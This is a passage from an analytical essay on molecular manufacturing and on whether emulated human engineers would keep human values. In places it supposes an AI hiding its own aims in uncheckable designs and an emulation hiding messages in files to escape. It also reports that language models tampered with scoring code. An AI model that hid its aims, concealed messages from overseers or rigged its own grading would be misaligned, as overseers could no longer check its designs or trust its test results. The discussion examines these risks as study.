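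Fast designers cannot help if no design would work, and some chemists have argued for decades that none would. *Critique of Nanotechnology* (Garfinkel 1990) collects several early objections. Robert Silby, a chemist at MIT, told Garfinkel that molecules vibrate and bend, so they would not behave like the rigid machine parts Drexler described. Garfinkel argued that a single atom would stick to any molecular arm that picked it up, and that removing it might take more energy than the machine had. An arm could hold a larger fragment by bonding to it or caging it. But proteins that hold fragments by bonding each work with only one or two kinds, and he doubted that anyone could design an arm to handle arbitrary fragments.

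Drexler replied in the same debate that assemblers would generally build with reactive groups of atoms rather than single atoms, and would position these groups to within a tenth of a nanometre. He admitted that his language had sometimes suggested literal atom-by-atom construction.

Richard Smalley, a chemist and Nobel laureate, gave the objections their best-known names, the "fat fingers problem" and the "sticky fingers problem", in lectures and a 2001 article, as C&EN's *Drexler Smalley Debate* recounts. The fat fingers problem is that an assembler would need many arms to control all the atoms near a reaction, and the arms, made of atoms themselves, would not fit in the space. The sticky fingers problem is that the arms could not let go of the atoms they held. In an open letter on the Foresight Institute's website, Drexler answered that enzymes and ribosomes position reactive molecules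 without such fingers, and that assemblers would not need them either.

Smalley then argued that controlled chemistry like that of enzymes requires water, which would rule out the dry, hard machines Drexler wanted to build. In a 2004 letter, reprinted in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler wrote that he had heard of scientists who endorsed Smalley's conclusions but none who would endorse the claim about water. Neither man could settle the dispute by argument, because nobody had yet built a complicated structure by positioning reactive molecules.

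The US National Academies came to much the same position. Their committee on the national nanotechnology programme held a workshop in February 2005, and the National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006) gives its view on whether molecular-scale manufacturing is feasible. According to the passages in the Foresight Institute's *National Academies Nanotechnology Report Calls for Experimentation Toward Molecular Manufacturing*, the committee thought the reliability of such systems was very hard to predict and found no verifiable experiments to support a prediction. It described the theoretical studies as "visionary engineering analysis" and called for experiments to test them. Foresight was fairly pleased with the committee's position, and it wanted molecular manufacturing to succeed.

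CBN's experiments are the kind the committee had in mind, and their results count against several of the old objections in their general form. Barrera and colleagues removed single hydrogen atoms in 27 of 28 trials, in a vacuum without water. The tool needs no fingers around the reaction, because it holds its carbon pair by a single bond and leaves the other end free to react. It also lets go, because the microscope pulls until a bond breaks, which supplies the energy that Garfinkel thought a molecular arm would lack. Cowie and colleagues built outward from the surface, adding a second carbon pair to one already in place and making a chain of four.

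The objections still apply in narrower forms. Silby's point about vibration matters least in the extreme cold of these experiments, and an assembler at room temperature would have to cope with much more motion. The arm that moves the tool is a large laboratory instrument. The largest carbon pattern CBN has placed is an X of 18 atoms, and its largest silicon removal took out about ten atoms to make an L. CBN's staff wrote all three papers, hold patents on parts of the work and keep the underlying data private, so outside laboratories would have to repeat the experiments to confirm the results.

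Errors may be the hardest problem. If each operation succeeds with probability *p*, and engineers cannot repair mistakes, then a structure that needs *n* operations comes out right with probability *p*^*n*. If *p* is 93 percent, nine operations in a row succeed about half the time, and a hundred in a row less than once in a thousand attempts. Garfinkel describes assemblers as up to a few hundred atoms across, so each could contain millions of atoms. For an even chance of completing a million operations without a mistake, the error rate would have to be below one in 1.4 million. Being able to repair mistakes would greatly relax this requirement. Blue and colleagues report a first example of repair, in which they found a stray silicon atom on the surface and removed it with another tool.

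Wang, an investor, estimates that published work covers 60 to 70 percent of one roadmap's requirements for an early molecular workstation. He says the missing parts include diamond surfaces and a single machine with several tools. Such a workstation, which a person operates, is far simpler than an assembler that could copy itself. The claim that nobody could ever build things by positioning reactive molecules is much harder to defend in 2026 than it was in 2003. It is still unknown whether anyone can do this millions of times, reliably and at a useful temperature, and engineers will have to find out largely in the laboratory.

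### Design software without general goals

Like emulated people, technical AI, the kind that deals with the physical world, could speed up the thinking. Drexler thought it might be easier to build than social AI because it would not have to imitate a human mind. One of his examples was EURISKO, a program by Douglas Lenat of Stanford that proposed designs, tried them in a simulator and kept the rules of thumb that worked. Lenat used it to design a fleet that won every round of the 1981 national tournament of a naval war game, and he won again in 1982 under changed rules. He credited about 60 percent of the results to himself and 40 percent to the program.

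Drexler expected engineers to hand over more and more of the work to such programs, until people mostly set goals and chose among solutions. The Foresight Institute's *From Feynman to Nanofactories* similarly argues that the most useful AI for desktop factories, which would build products from molecular fragments, would be engineering software thousands of times faster than human teams. Such software would not need the full range of human thought.

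Protein design, where Drexler's route to an assembler begins, has moved a long way in this direction. In 1986 no program could predict how a long natural protein would fold. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reported a median error of 0.96 ångströms in the position of the protein's backbone, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method had an error of 2.8 ångströms.

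Other programs design proteins that do not exist in nature. *De novo design of protein structure and function with RFdiffusion* (Watson, Juergens and colleagues, 2023) reports that 19 percent of the binding proteins designed and tested attached to their targets, roughly a hundred times the success rate of the group's older method. Enzymes are harder to design because they must hold a molecule in the right position through every stage of a reaction. *Computational design of serine hydrolases* (Lauko, Pellock and colleagues, 2025) describes new enzymes with efficiencies of up to 2.2 × 10^5 per molar per second, which is comparable to a typical natural enzyme, though on a fairly easy test reaction.

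Software like this reduces both terms in the time formula. It proposes candidates that would have taken people months to find, and more of them work, so the laboratory makes and measures fewer failures. Suppose that in the invented example it halved the thinking to 9 years and cut the waiting from 12 years to 8. Ordinary engineers using it would finish in 17 years, not much later than the 15.6 years that emulated engineers would need without it at a speedup of 5. Emulated engineers using the software would finish in 9.8 years.

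A protein-design program also has no general goals. It takes a description of what the engineer wants, returns a structure and stops. Its users do not have to ask whether it shares human values, although they could still misuse its designs.

AlphaFold's main weakness is that it depends on earlier laboratory work. It learned from roughly 170,000 protein structures that scientists had determined over decades. CBN has published a few hundred attempts to place carbon atoms on silicon. A program for designing mechanosynthesis tools would have to learn mostly from simulations, including the kind of simulation that could not distinguish two nearly equal bonds.

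General-purpose AI is also starting to contribute, though the credit can be hard to assign. In September 2026 Anthropic, an AI company, said that its language model Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*). A group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude (New York Times, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*). If so, the episode is weak evidence that AI can do without the slow part of the work. Using a general system like Claude as an engineer also raises questions about its aims that using a protein-design program does not.

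CBN's papers give a fair idea of the work that specialised software would leave to people. A scanning tunnelling microscope normally maps a surface by moving a sharp tip over it and measuring a tiny electric current, and for decades researchers struggled to determine which atoms were at the end of the tip. Barrera and colleagues reversed the arrangement. They stood tall molecules on the sample and used each one to image the flat end of the probe, which then became the building site. A program that searches for better tool molecules would not find this idea, because its search does not include changes to the microscope.

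Interpreting the results takes judgement too. To identify their first carbon structure, Cowie and colleagues compared images with simulations, ruled out known defects and checked the result against a structure that others at CBN had made by a different method. They have two explanations for one unwanted product and cannot yet tell which is right, so someone has to decide whether the answer is worth more microscope time. An assembler would add many such decisions, since its designers would have to fit hundreds of parts into one machine and choose which weaknesses to accept.

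Invention and judgement of this kind need broad intelligence, but perhaps not a human mind. Human values matter most when the team decides what an assembler should be able to build and how to keep its copies from spreading. While experiments take days or months, biological people can make those decisions at ordinary speed without delaying the project much. Once assemblers can run experiments in minutes, the week that people need to consider a design will be the slowest part of the work.

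## Whether a copied brain keeps human values

The laboratory would trust its twenty emulated engineers with an assembler because they are copies of people it already trusts. It reasons that a person's values are part of how her brain works, so a copy that works the same way has the same values, and nobody has to write them down or train them into the copy.

In the notation from the first section, a brain has a state *x* and a rule *f* that determines the next state from the current state and incoming signals. Whether the chemist would skip a safety check at her manager's request depends on *x*, on *f* and on how the manager asks. An emulation that reproduces *x* and *f* also reproduces her answer, and her answers to questions nobody thought to ask before the scan. Builders of de novo AI have a harder job. Eth points out that they must work out how to give an AI any chosen set of values and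 how to describe values such as fairness or happiness in terms the AI can use.

Even if the reasoning is right, the copy has one chemist's values, not humanity's, so a faithful copy of a cruel chemist would also be cruel.

### Three ways an assembler could do harm

If the laboratory succeeds and its assembler then harms people, the designers may have had harmful aims, or they may have been decent people working for an owner who did. It could also be that everyone meant well, but the design had a flaw or a thief copied it.

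Copying a person's values mainly reduces the risk that the designer has hidden aims of its own. An AI built from scratch might cooperate for years while pursuing such an aim, and hide what it needs in a design too complicated for anyone to check. A laboratory that has known its chemist for a decade has much less reason to fear this from a faithful copy of her.

Her values offer less protection against the owner. A decent engineer can refuse to build a weapon, but the owner of an emulation has powers that no employer has over a living person. Salamon and Shulman note that someone could save a copy of a mind and restart it later, and that a "Big Brother" could use this to keep its goals in a particular arrangement. If the chemist refuses a request, the owner can also restart her from that morning's copy, which has no memory of the refusal, and word the request differently. If each wording has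 an independent 5 percent chance of persuading her, the chance that at least one of forty works is 1 − 0.95^40, or about 87 percent.

The owner could do this on a private server, where no inspector would see it. The careers advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours says on its whole brain emulation page that digital people would not die or age, so they could lock in one set of values for a very long time, in the worst case under a stable totalitarian government. Emulation might therefore shift some of the danger from designers to owners.

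Good values help a little against accidents, because a conscientious engineer checks her work. But she could still fail to predict which of two nearly equal bonds will break, and her values would not protect the finished design from theft. The laboratory would therefore still need Drexler's precautions against runaway replicators.

### Reasons to expect the values to carry over

Eth gives several reasons to think emulation would be fairly safe without much special work on safety. Brains tolerate small disturbances, so small mistakes in the copy may not matter, but there is no reason to expect the same tolerance from an AI system built from scratch. Psychologists and psychiatrists already know how to look for antisocial tendencies in people and could do the same with an emulation. Society could also choose whom to copy, and most people would rather upload someone more ethical than themselves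 than someone less ethical.

He adds that a bad emulation would be a limited disaster, because the world already has billions of human-level minds and none has taken it over. This argument is weaker for the laboratory's engineers than for emulations in general, since whoever had the first working assembler would be far more powerful than an ordinary person.

A thought experiment also supports the claim. If a perfect copy of the chemist were made tonight, tomorrow she would want the same children to be safe, dislike the same colleague, and think that replicators should be contained. She would probably feel protective towards the original, unless the original mistreated her, for example by forcing her to work for nothing. Nobody can describe an AI built from scratch whose good intentions are as easy to believe in, though the copy's are easy to believe in because the thought experiment assumes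 a perfect copy.

Some supporters of uploading go further and suspect that a person's values are about as complicated as her whole mind, so the only way to find out what she would want in a new situation is to run something that reasons as she does. If they are right, an AI that served her very well would contain something close to an emulation of her, and copying her brain would be the direct way to get one. This is a conjecture. Good doctors and old friends act well on someone's behalf with only a rough model of her, though they share most of her instincts and have far less power over her than an advanced AI might.

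An emulation's instincts may matter most to whether it keeps human values. In the comments on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay from the AI safety community, the researcher Steven Byrnes separates the brain's learning machinery from the circuits behind its innate drives. He thinks the cortex runs one large, fairly uniform learning algorithm, while the drives come from what he calls the "Steering Subsystem", mostly in the hypothalamus and brainstem. He argues that if people can be nice and make the future better, a sufficiently human-like artificial mind can too.

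Byrnes's picture supports the claim but also shows how it could fail. An emulation with a good cortex and faulty drives might be as clever as the chemist but lack the compassion that made the laboratory trust her. He describes the drive circuits as a tangle of a few thousand small groups of neurons, each with its own job, such as tracking loneliness. Researchers carefully characterise about ten groups each year, so at that rate three thousand would take three centuries. Byrnes wants large-scale wiring maps to speed this up. He expects them to show researchers where to look, but he doesn't think a map alone would reveal which cells produce compassion.

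If a scan of the whole brain, together with general knowledge of neurons, contains everything that matters, a copy can keep human values without anyone understanding how the brain produces them. The scan includes the hypothalamus, so it captures a chemist's compassion along with her knowledge of chemistry.

### The rules a scan cannot show

A scan records one moment, but a working brain changes on several timescales. Within milliseconds, a neuron adds up its inputs and fires or stays quiet, and biologists have had good equations for this for decades. Over the next second or so, a recently active synapse becomes temporarily stronger or weaker. Over minutes to hours, synapses undergo lasting changes in strength. Over days to weeks, neurons grow new synapses and lose old ones. People learn through the slow changes, which the update rules describe. These changes depend on chains of enzymes, genes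 switching on and off, and the making of new proteins, and scientists understand them much less well than the fast electrical signals.

To work out a rule by observation, a scientist has to observe a synapse before and after something happens to it. The microscopes that can show every synapse in a piece of brain work on dead, chemically fixed tissue, so each synapse can be observed only once. In the notation above, the scan gives *x* at a single time, but learning *f* requires many before-and-after pairs. The scan might record clues, such as which receptor proteins sit at each synapse, but it can't show what a synapse would have done after a night's sleep.

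The laboratory has to get the rules of synaptic learning from somewhere else. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo that is sceptical of the idea, describes two serious options. Technicians could grow human neurons in dishes, stimulate them, kill them at chosen times and record what had changed. A million such measurements might cost about $100 million, and a hundred million $5 billion to $10 billion. Each batch of neurons needs one to three months to mature. Alternatively, programmers could simulate synapses molecule by molecule, which at present costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much per measurement. Nobody knows how many measurements would be enough, or whether existing models of synaptic learning, which reproduce the results of particular laboratory stimulation patterns, also hold for the messier activity of a brain in everyday life.

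According to the memo, people probably differ mostly in their wiring and much less in their update rules. If so, scientists could work out the rules once and use them for all twenty engineers, perhaps with adjustments for each person's genes.

Leaving out the rules for learning would avoid the risk of getting them wrong. An emulation with fixed synapses would keep the values the chemist had on the day of the scan, for as long as it could be said to have values at all. But *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that such a copy might be accurate for one second or thirty, and would no longer be after ten minutes, because thinking and forming new concepts also depend on the slower changes. An emulation that stays accurate so briefly could not design an assembler, so the engineers have to be able to learn, and the laboratory has to trust its rules for learning.

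### What small errors might do to a person

The 2026 memo's main argument about fidelity is based on how slight chemical changes affect an otherwise normal brain. SSRI antidepressants change how people process emotion. Anti-anxiety drugs such as benzodiazepines impair the formation of new memories. Sleep loss badly impairs memory, partly by disrupting protein production. Changing one amino acid in the enzyme COMT measurably affects people's style of thinking. By contrast, people who lose large amounts of brain tissue to injury or surgery can often still think and speak.

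The memo concludes from this that the brain's fast electrical activity is robust but its slow learning processes are delicate. An emulation with slightly wrong update rules would probably still be coherent. Like someone who has taken a drug for years, she would be recognisably the same person, but with altered learning, emotional control and personality. In a worse case, wrong rules could push her into states that no living brain can enter, and nobody could predict what she would be like.

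The examples show more about mood and memory than about values. Millions of people take SSRIs, and they don't usually become indifferent to whether their work kills anyone. People who have slept four hours are irritable and forgetful, but most still object to murder. This fits Eth's point that brains tolerate small disturbances, and it is the best reply to the memo. A trait as basic as compassion may have many supports, so that no single error removes it.

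The reply has a weakness, though. A living brain can adjust to a drug because the mechanisms it uses to adjust are intact, and a doctor can stop the drug. A mistake in an emulation's rules applies to every synapse of a given type, all the time, and may lie in those mechanisms themselves. People also tested the drugs on the memo's list and kept them because most patients stay recognisably themselves, whereas nobody has selected an emulation's errors for being mild.

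Eth's paper sketches the expected safety of an AI against its likeness to a human brain as a J-shaped curve. As a design becomes more brain-like, it first becomes less safe, because it gets messier and harder to fit to any values its builders choose. Safety rises only when the design is close to a real human brain, since it then has human values of its own. Eth based the curve on argument, not data. If its shape is roughly right, an emulation with minor faults is somewhere on the rising part of the curve, but no one can say how far up.

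Whether the copy keeps human values also depends on how the laboratory fills the gaps in its knowledge. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording the activity of single cells across a human brain will probably never be feasible, for physical and ethical reasons, so modellers will have to extrapolate from animals or from indirect measurements. If they don't know how a certain kind of neuron learns, a tempting shortcut is to use machine learning to train a substitute until the whole emulation behaves sensibly. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* objects that this adds something non-human to the copy. Its hypothetical example is a near-emulation that behaves just like a person over thirty seconds but slowly diverges from her, because its learning rules are as effective as human ones but not the same.

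A true emulation of the chemist should act like her even in situations that nobody tested, whereas a simulation trained on her behaviour comes with evidence only about situations like those in its training. Usefulness is also much easier to train for than goodness, because a programmer can check within an hour whether the emulation solves chemistry problems but has no similar test for whether it would keep a promise once the promise became inconvenient. The essay argues that a project could easily end up with a capable mind that falls well short of being a human one.

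This objection is strongest against training on the behaviour of the whole brain. If the programmers instead train each substitute to match measurements of real human neurons, before and after stimulation, they are still using machine learning, but to learn a part of *f*. Errors would remain, but they would have no particular tendency to favour competence over kindness. The expensive dish experiments that provide these measurements are therefore worth more for safety than their cost suggests, though a laboratory in a hurry would be tempted to skip them.

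### How anyone could tell

The scan kills the chemist, so the laboratory cannot run the simplest test, which would be to put her and her copy in separate rooms and compare them for a year. It can compare the copy only with records and memories of her, which might include her notebooks, years of messages, video of her at work, and her friends' opinions. These show how she behaved in her old life, but the laboratory wants to know how she would have behaved in a situation she never faced.

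Scientists also have no agreed standard for when an emulation is "good enough" to test a copy against, according to a commentator named Brown, quoted by MIT's McGovern Institute for brain research. Brown worries that people could give up their health or their agency for a digital model that is not really them. Sandberg and Bostrom's looser standard, that the model's errors should be smaller than the brain's own noise, helps with the firing of neurons but is harder to apply to character. This is because the chemist was kinder on some days than others and changed over the years, and one life does not show the full range of people she might have become.

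Testing would naturally start with animals. The same McGovern page quotes Davy Deng, a doctoral student working towards a digital brain, who considers the nervous system of a small worm the most promising starting point. With mice, the laboratory could train an animal in a maze, scan it, and see whether the emulated mouse remembers the route. It could then teach the emulated mouse a new maze and compare its progress with that of living mice from the same litter. This would test the update rules, and failure would be decisive evidence against them, but success would be little evidence about honesty or ambition. The 2026 memo suggests that a careful project might add other species, such as monkeys, before scanning a person, and describes long-term behaviour as particularly hard to validate.

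The laboratory could run a doubtful human emulation for a minute or so, ask her what feels different or wrong, then correct the model and try again. She would mention a lost sense of smell, but she might not notice that her sympathy had faded, much as people who have been drinking often think they can drive. Her friends and a psychiatrist would be better judges, but psychiatrists know the disorders of living brains, and a software error could produce one that no patient has ever had.

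Repeated testing would help more. Salamon and Shulman point out that an employer could test an emulation, restart it from the same starting point and test it again, which nobody can do with a person. The laboratory could offer a bribe in three hundred different ways, each to a fresh copy with no memory of the other offers. If she refused every time, and the trials were independent, the laboratory could be about 95 percent confident that she would accept fewer than 1 percent of such offers. At $40,000 an hour and real-time speed, three hundred day-long trials would cost $288 million. The laboratory could also build two emulations from the same scan using rival versions of the update rules, and look for questions they answer differently. Different answers would mean that at least one emulation was wrong about her, but both could also give the same wrong answer.

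Slow errors are the ones most likely to escape. Suppose a faulty rule makes the chemist a little less cautious every day, by a thousandth of the difference between a careful person and a reckless one. After a week of tests she has moved less than one percent of the way, which no examiner would notice. After a thousand subjective days she is reckless, and at a speedup of 5 that takes about seven months by the calendar. Longer tests would catch this, but the laboratory built the emulations to save time. (Healthy minds also change with experience, and the next section takes that up.)

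### Whom to copy

If an emulation preserved a person's values perfectly, the choice of person would matter more. Human values include cruelty, ambition and the certainty that has led people to kill for a faith or a theory. Other people usually limit what one cruel or ambitious person can do. Someone who controlled the first assembler might face no such limit, and an exact copy of a tyrant would be about as frightening as a hostile AI.

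Volunteers for a scan that kills them would also be unusual. Some would be reckless or fanatical, and others would want power, or a long life by any means. Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues (2021) found in *The dark path to eternal life* that people who score higher on Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others for one's own ends, approve more of mind uploading. They had expected psychopathy, a related trait, to predict approval instead. They conclude that people with antisocial personalities could take up the technology in disproportionate numbers.

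The finding doesn't fully support that conclusion. Approving of a technology in a questionnaire is very different from agreeing to die for it. The result also concerns who might volunteer if anyone could, but the laboratory needs only twenty people and can turn the rest away. Many sane and generous people have accepted a high risk of death for a cause, in wars, early aviation and mountaineering. Someone with a few weeks left to live also gives up much less by agreeing than a healthy person does.

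The shortage of candidates is a bigger problem. The laboratory wants people who understand mechanosynthesis or protein design, have good character, and will agree to a fatal procedure with an uncertain result. Few people have the expertise, and fewer still meet the other requirements. A laboratory short of candidates might relax the character requirement because it is the hardest to measure.

Eth expects early emulations to be more ethical than average, because the public would argue about whom to choose. He admits that this expectation may fail in a world like that of Hanson's later book *The Age of Em*, where firms copy whichever workers earn the most. A secretive molecular engineering project would have neither a public debate nor an open market. The owner would choose the engineers, and an owner with bad aims could pick ones who shared them.

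Having twenty different people on the team gives some protection, because if one turns out to be dangerous, the others can notice and band together, as people do now. Eth suggests that a well-coordinated group from several cultures could come closer to what humanity as a whole would want than any single person. An owner could save nineteen scans by making twenty copies of one outstanding chemist, but would lose this protection, because the copies would all share the same weakness and none would be likely to spot it.

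The best argument for trusting a copied person is that others have known the original for a long time. A woman of fifty has had decades of chances to cheat when nobody was looking, and colleagues and family have seen some of what she did. No test of an AI system lasts that long or covers such varied circumstances. But she built that record while she had a body, a salary and laws that applied to her, and the copy would have none of these unless someone provided them.

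### Waking up as a copy

The copy wakes up knowing that the original is dead and that her existence depends on electricity someone else pays for. She needs at least a simulated body and surroundings to stay in touch with the world. If those are poor, her condition resembles severe paralysis. Many people with paralysis remain sane and communicative, which suggests that a crude virtual body would not by itself destroy her character. She also knows that the laboratory can pause her, restart her, or run another copy of her without telling her.

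An emulation with good human values could still become untrustworthy from the laboratory's point of view. If the laboratory makes her work long hours with no pay and no way to leave, she may conclude that she is a prisoner and try to escape. She might hide a message in a design file or bargain with the only thing she has, her work on the assembler. She could do this even if she were copied faithfully, because wanting to be free is one of the human values she would keep.

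The 2026 memo expresses doubt that even a perfect copy would stay trustworthy in circumstances this strange. One reply is that decent treatment would remove much of a copy's motive to act against the laboratory. The laboratory could scan only people who had agreed to the terms in detail, give the copies legal standing and contact with their families, and let them stop. The copies would then be colleagues, who are usually reliable.

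However, a laboratory that respects its emulations as people would have to give up some of its best ways of checking that they are safe. The tests described above involve restarting a person hundreds of times and trying to corrupt her each time, which would give her good reasons to resent the laboratory. Salamon and Shulman recognise that moral objections might prevent controls of that kind.

### Language models as the alternative

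The memo's last objection is that human values might be less of an advantage than they sound, and its summary calls the safety case for emulation "weak". According to the memo, researchers can see much more of what happens inside a language model than inside a brain, and by the time anyone could build an emulation, AI companies would have spent far more effort on designing, aligning and testing their models. It isn't obvious that people are as trustworthy as the resulting models.

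Part of this advantage would disappear once an emulation existed, because every synapse would be stored as a number that researchers could inspect. Interpreting those numbers would be harder. Salamon compares the brain to "spaghetti code", a program so tangled that changing one part has unpredictable effects elsewhere. Researchers also have years of practice studying language models, which they can easily copy, alter and rerun, but none studying emulated people.

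Language models' behaviour in tests is less reassuring. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has reported that some models cheated on scored tasks, for instance by tampering with the scoring code instead of doing the work.

Cheating of this kind shows that a model can score well without doing what its makers wanted. That weakens the memo's case, which relies partly on testing, because passed tests are reassuring only if the model passed them honestly. The cheating does not prove that a model has harmful aims of its own.

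This counts in favour of copied people as far as conduct is concerned. People cheat too, but a chemist who has never faked a result in a decade at the laboratory probably wouldn't rewrite the code that marks her work. Taking shortcuts to a good score is also a bad habit in someone designing assemblers, because she might weaken a safety test until her replicator passed it, without wishing anyone harm.

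The same reports partly support the memo on the question of inspection. Testers can give a language model the same task many times, read what it wrote along the way and count how often it cheated. But they may miss some cases, and catching a model cheating does not stop it from cheating again.

Nobody has built an emulation, so emulations have no record of failures like the one published for language models. Comparing real language models with an imaginary emulation that works perfectly makes copying look better than it is. The fair comparison is with an early emulation that runs on update rules its builders inferred from neurons in dishes and that has had a few hundred days of expensive testing. Such an emulation might well be kinder than a language model, but it would be much harder for the laboratory to show that it was.

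Emulations should also be compared with living engineers. A copy can at best be as trustworthy as the original, and any fault in the copying could make it less so. The memo estimates that a senior professional's time costs about $200 an hour, while an emulation costs $8,000 to $40,000 for each hour of work. Where people can keep up with the experiments, giving a living chemist better software secures human values more cheaply and more certainly than copying her brain.

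## Value drift in fast and copied minds

Even a copy that matches the chemist perfectly on its first day could later become someone the laboratory would not have chosen. People change over a career, and an emulated engineer may live a whole career in a few calendar years, among copies of herself and under an owner who can pause or delete her.

### Telling drift from other changes

Suppose the emulated chemist stops running a safety test. She may have learned that it never detects anything, which changes her beliefs but not her values. She may have thought hard about risk and reached a view that her earlier self would have accepted on hearing the reasons. A faulty update rule may have been wearing down her caution since the first day, which is a copying error. The change is value drift only if the copy is accurate, the test is useful, and she has gradually come to care less about the people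 it protects.

When an emulated chemist stops running a test, her behavior looks the same to the laboratory whatever her reason. Asking her why helps only so far, because she answers with the values she has now, and people tend to approve of whatever they have come to care about. The important question is whether she would have endorsed the change beforehand. The laboratory can start the copy of her it saved on the first day and ask it, which is impossible with a living person.

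The definition of drift also covers changes that the people relying on her would have rejected, and their judgement can be self-serving. If she decides after ten subjective years that emulations should be free to quit, her original might well agree, and only the owner would call it drift.

### Long lives apart from everyone else

How much subjective time the engineers live through depends on whether the laboratory pauses them while they wait. In the invented project from the section on fast thinking, with 18 years of thinking and 12 of waiting, a team with a speedup of 5 finishes in 15.6 calendar years. Each engineer lives through 78 subjective years if run the whole time, but only 18 if paused during every wait, which is fewer than the 30 that a biological team would spend on the same job. At a speedup of 50, the totals are about 620 years without pauses and 18 with them. Pausing can therefore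 largely avoid very long lives, but it gives up the extra analysis that fast engineers could do between experiments.

Separation from other people is harder to avoid. At a speedup of 5, the chemist waits five weeks between her sister's weekly calls, and an hour's call takes her five hours unless she slows down for it. Hanson said on The Jim Rutt Show that his best estimate for a typical emulation is a speed about 1,000 times a person's. The chemist would then wait 19 years between calls, and would live through eighty years while her sister aged by about a month. Twenty engineers who talk mostly to one another for that long would probably develop their own manners and loyalties, and perhaps their own morals.

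A fast team lives apart from everyone else because of its speed, even if nobody confines it, and Hanson's article in Extropy gives a reason to worry about this. He notes that short people do not rise up and kill tall people, partly because some of their best friends are tall. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, such as neighbouring nations, or slaves and their owners. He therefore wants uploads to live, work and trade among ordinary people, and thinks it would be unwise to banish them to space or treat them as property.

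There is little evidence from humans. In 2010 and 2011, six men completed a 520-day stay in a mock spacecraft in Moscow. They had volunteered, could have left, and knew when they would go home. Prisoners in long solitary confinement, who have none of these advantages, often become anxious or paranoid. The emulated engineers would have company but might have no release date. Neither human case comes close to 78 years.

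Studies that track adults' personalities for decades are a little more encouraging. They generally find that people become somewhat more conscientious and emotionally steady by middle age, and that differences between people grow more stable as they get older. A laboratory might therefore prefer to scan someone in middle age. But these studies mostly measure traits rather than values, and a conscientious person can work for a terrible cause. Their subjects also had ageing bodies, families and neighbours, and none lived through the 150 years that a fast emulation might experience.

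### Minds that grow rigid

Hanson expects minds to wear out with experience. In *The Age of Em*, he compares an old mind to a large program that becomes harder to change with every modification. At the speed he considers typical, an emulation experiences about a century in the month that the emulation economy takes to double. After that, he said on The Jim Rutt Show, it has to retire because its mind is too fragile to compete with younger workers.

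In Extropy he had guessed that the limit might come after a few hundred or a few thousand subjective years, when uploads might go mad in some unknown way or become less able to learn. The drop to one century shows how loose the estimate is, because no one has ever observed a healthy mind at the age of 200.

In *Can you think of exceptions?*, a discussion on Hanson's blog, one reader asks for evidence that mental decline comes from anything other than an ageing body. Another replies that scientists often keep an outdated theory until they die, which biology doesn't easily explain. The example is only suggestive, because an old scientist has both an old brain and a long career invested in the theory. An emulation that did not simulate ageing would have only the career, so it could help show which matters.

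Research on ordinary ageing is mixed. *READY, FIRE, AIM*, a column in the local newspaper Pagosa Daily Post, quotes a December 2025 paper on when abilities peak. Fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, peaks near age 20, while career success tends to peak between 55 and 60. *Now, We Are All Old*, an essay by a psychologist, cites a review of 46 studies in which older adults were generally more psychologically flexible than younger ones. But this kind of flexibility means openness to one's feelings and awareness of the present, and a person could have plenty of it and still struggle to learn a new branch of chemistry.

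Rigidity is also different from drift, and a rigid engineer may be more likely to keep her values than a flexible one. But she may also keep an old judgement after the facts have changed. If she concluded in her tenth year that a containment wall was strong enough, she may not take in evidence in her ninetieth that it isn't. A retirement age set to address Hanson's worry about lost productivity would also limit drift.

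### Editing and selecting copies

An emulated engineer can alter her own mind more directly than any living person can. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, notes that programmers could change the software to mimic drugs, neurosurgery or genetic changes. He expects most alterations to leave an emulation impaired or mentally ill, but a few to make it more productive. Because the laboratory can delete the failures and reuse their hardware, it can try a great many alterations.

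The chemist might first remove her tiredness in the afternoons, then her boredom, then a nagging worry that slows her down. Each new version approves the next change, but the first version might be horrified by the last. If each of 35 changes reduces her caution by 2 percent, about half of it remains, since 0.98^35 ≈ 0.49.

Selection can change a team's values even if nobody edits a mind. Shulman imagines an employer who gives thousands or millions of copies different training, tests them all, makes the next generation from the best performers and deletes the rest. The effect on values depends on what makes a copy perform well.

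Suppose the laboratory gives a hundred copies of the chemist the same month of work and makes the next hundred from the copy that gets the most done. The copies will differ a little by the end of the month. The most productive of the hundred will be, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. If output has a correlation of 0.3 with skipping safety checks, that copy will also skip checks more than the average copy, by 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75 standard deviations. Each new copy inherits her whole state, so the shifts add up if the same spread develops each month, and four rounds move the habit by three standard deviations. The spread from a single month may be small, so four rounds might do little harm. Forty rounds would do ten times as much, even though no single copy changed much.

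Selecting for obedience would work the same way. An owner who keeps the copies that say yes and deletes the ones that argue may see this as good management, but will end up with engineers who agree even to requests the original would have refused.

Hanson expects markets to push in a similar direction. In Extropy he argues that investors would seek out capable people with "extreme and pliable values", because they would be the most likely to repay the loans that funded their copies. An investor could speed this up with the equivalent of drugs or even torture, rerunning each attempt from the same starting point. Hanson does not advocate this, and he suspects that people's values already vary enough to make it unnecessary. He also expects that a member of a million-copy family would try hard to be different from the others, which would create more variation to select from.

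Attitudes to death may change the most. Shulman notes that an employer could save an emulation at its most alert, start a fresh copy for each short job and delete it afterwards. He thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. Most people would object to being one of the deleted copies, so the practice favours emulations that don't mind. Shulman uses the term "superorganisms" for groups of related copies willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims, and argues that in a competitive market they would outbid everyone else for computing power.

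Such a change could also endanger other people. Shulman imagines two hostile powers, each able to destroy the other with a first strike but certain to lose 90 percent of its own inhabitants in retaliation. Ordinary people would regard that loss as a catastrophe, but a superorganism could replace its dead with copies once it had built new hardware. Engineers who came to think this way about losses might accept risks with an assembler that their originals would find appalling.

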